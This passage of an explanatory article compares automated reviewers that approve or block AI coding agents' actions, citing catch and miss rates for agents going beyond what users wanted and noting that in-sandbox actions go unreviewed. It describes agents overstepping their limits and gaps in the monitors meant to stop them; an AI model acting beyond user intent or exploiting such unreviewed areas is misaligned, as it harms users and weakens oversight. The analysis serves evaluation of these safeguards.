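In April 2026, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's 17% miss rate implies a catch rate of 83%, but on real cases. Invented cases may be easier to recognise, so the difference doesn't show which product is safer.

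Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This is a good measure of how rarely Auto-review blocks actions users want, but a weaker measure of accuracy, because users approve some things they shouldn't. If a user had approved a dangerous command without reading it, a correct denial by the reviewer would count as an error.

Auto-review can't catch harm that an agent does inside the sandbox, because it doesn't review actions there. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the system guarantees security. OpenAI still uses it to review its own agents' requests to leave the sandbox.

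### Beyond programming

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the latest edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor also start in auto mode on every plan.

The August figures cover only Claude Code. Programmers can undo many of an agent's mistakes with version control, and people can often recognize a dangerous command from its text alone. But an email that quotes another client's prices looks like any other email, and nobody can unsend it. A firm that used auto mode for its office agent would have to measure missed disapprovals on its own emails and payments.
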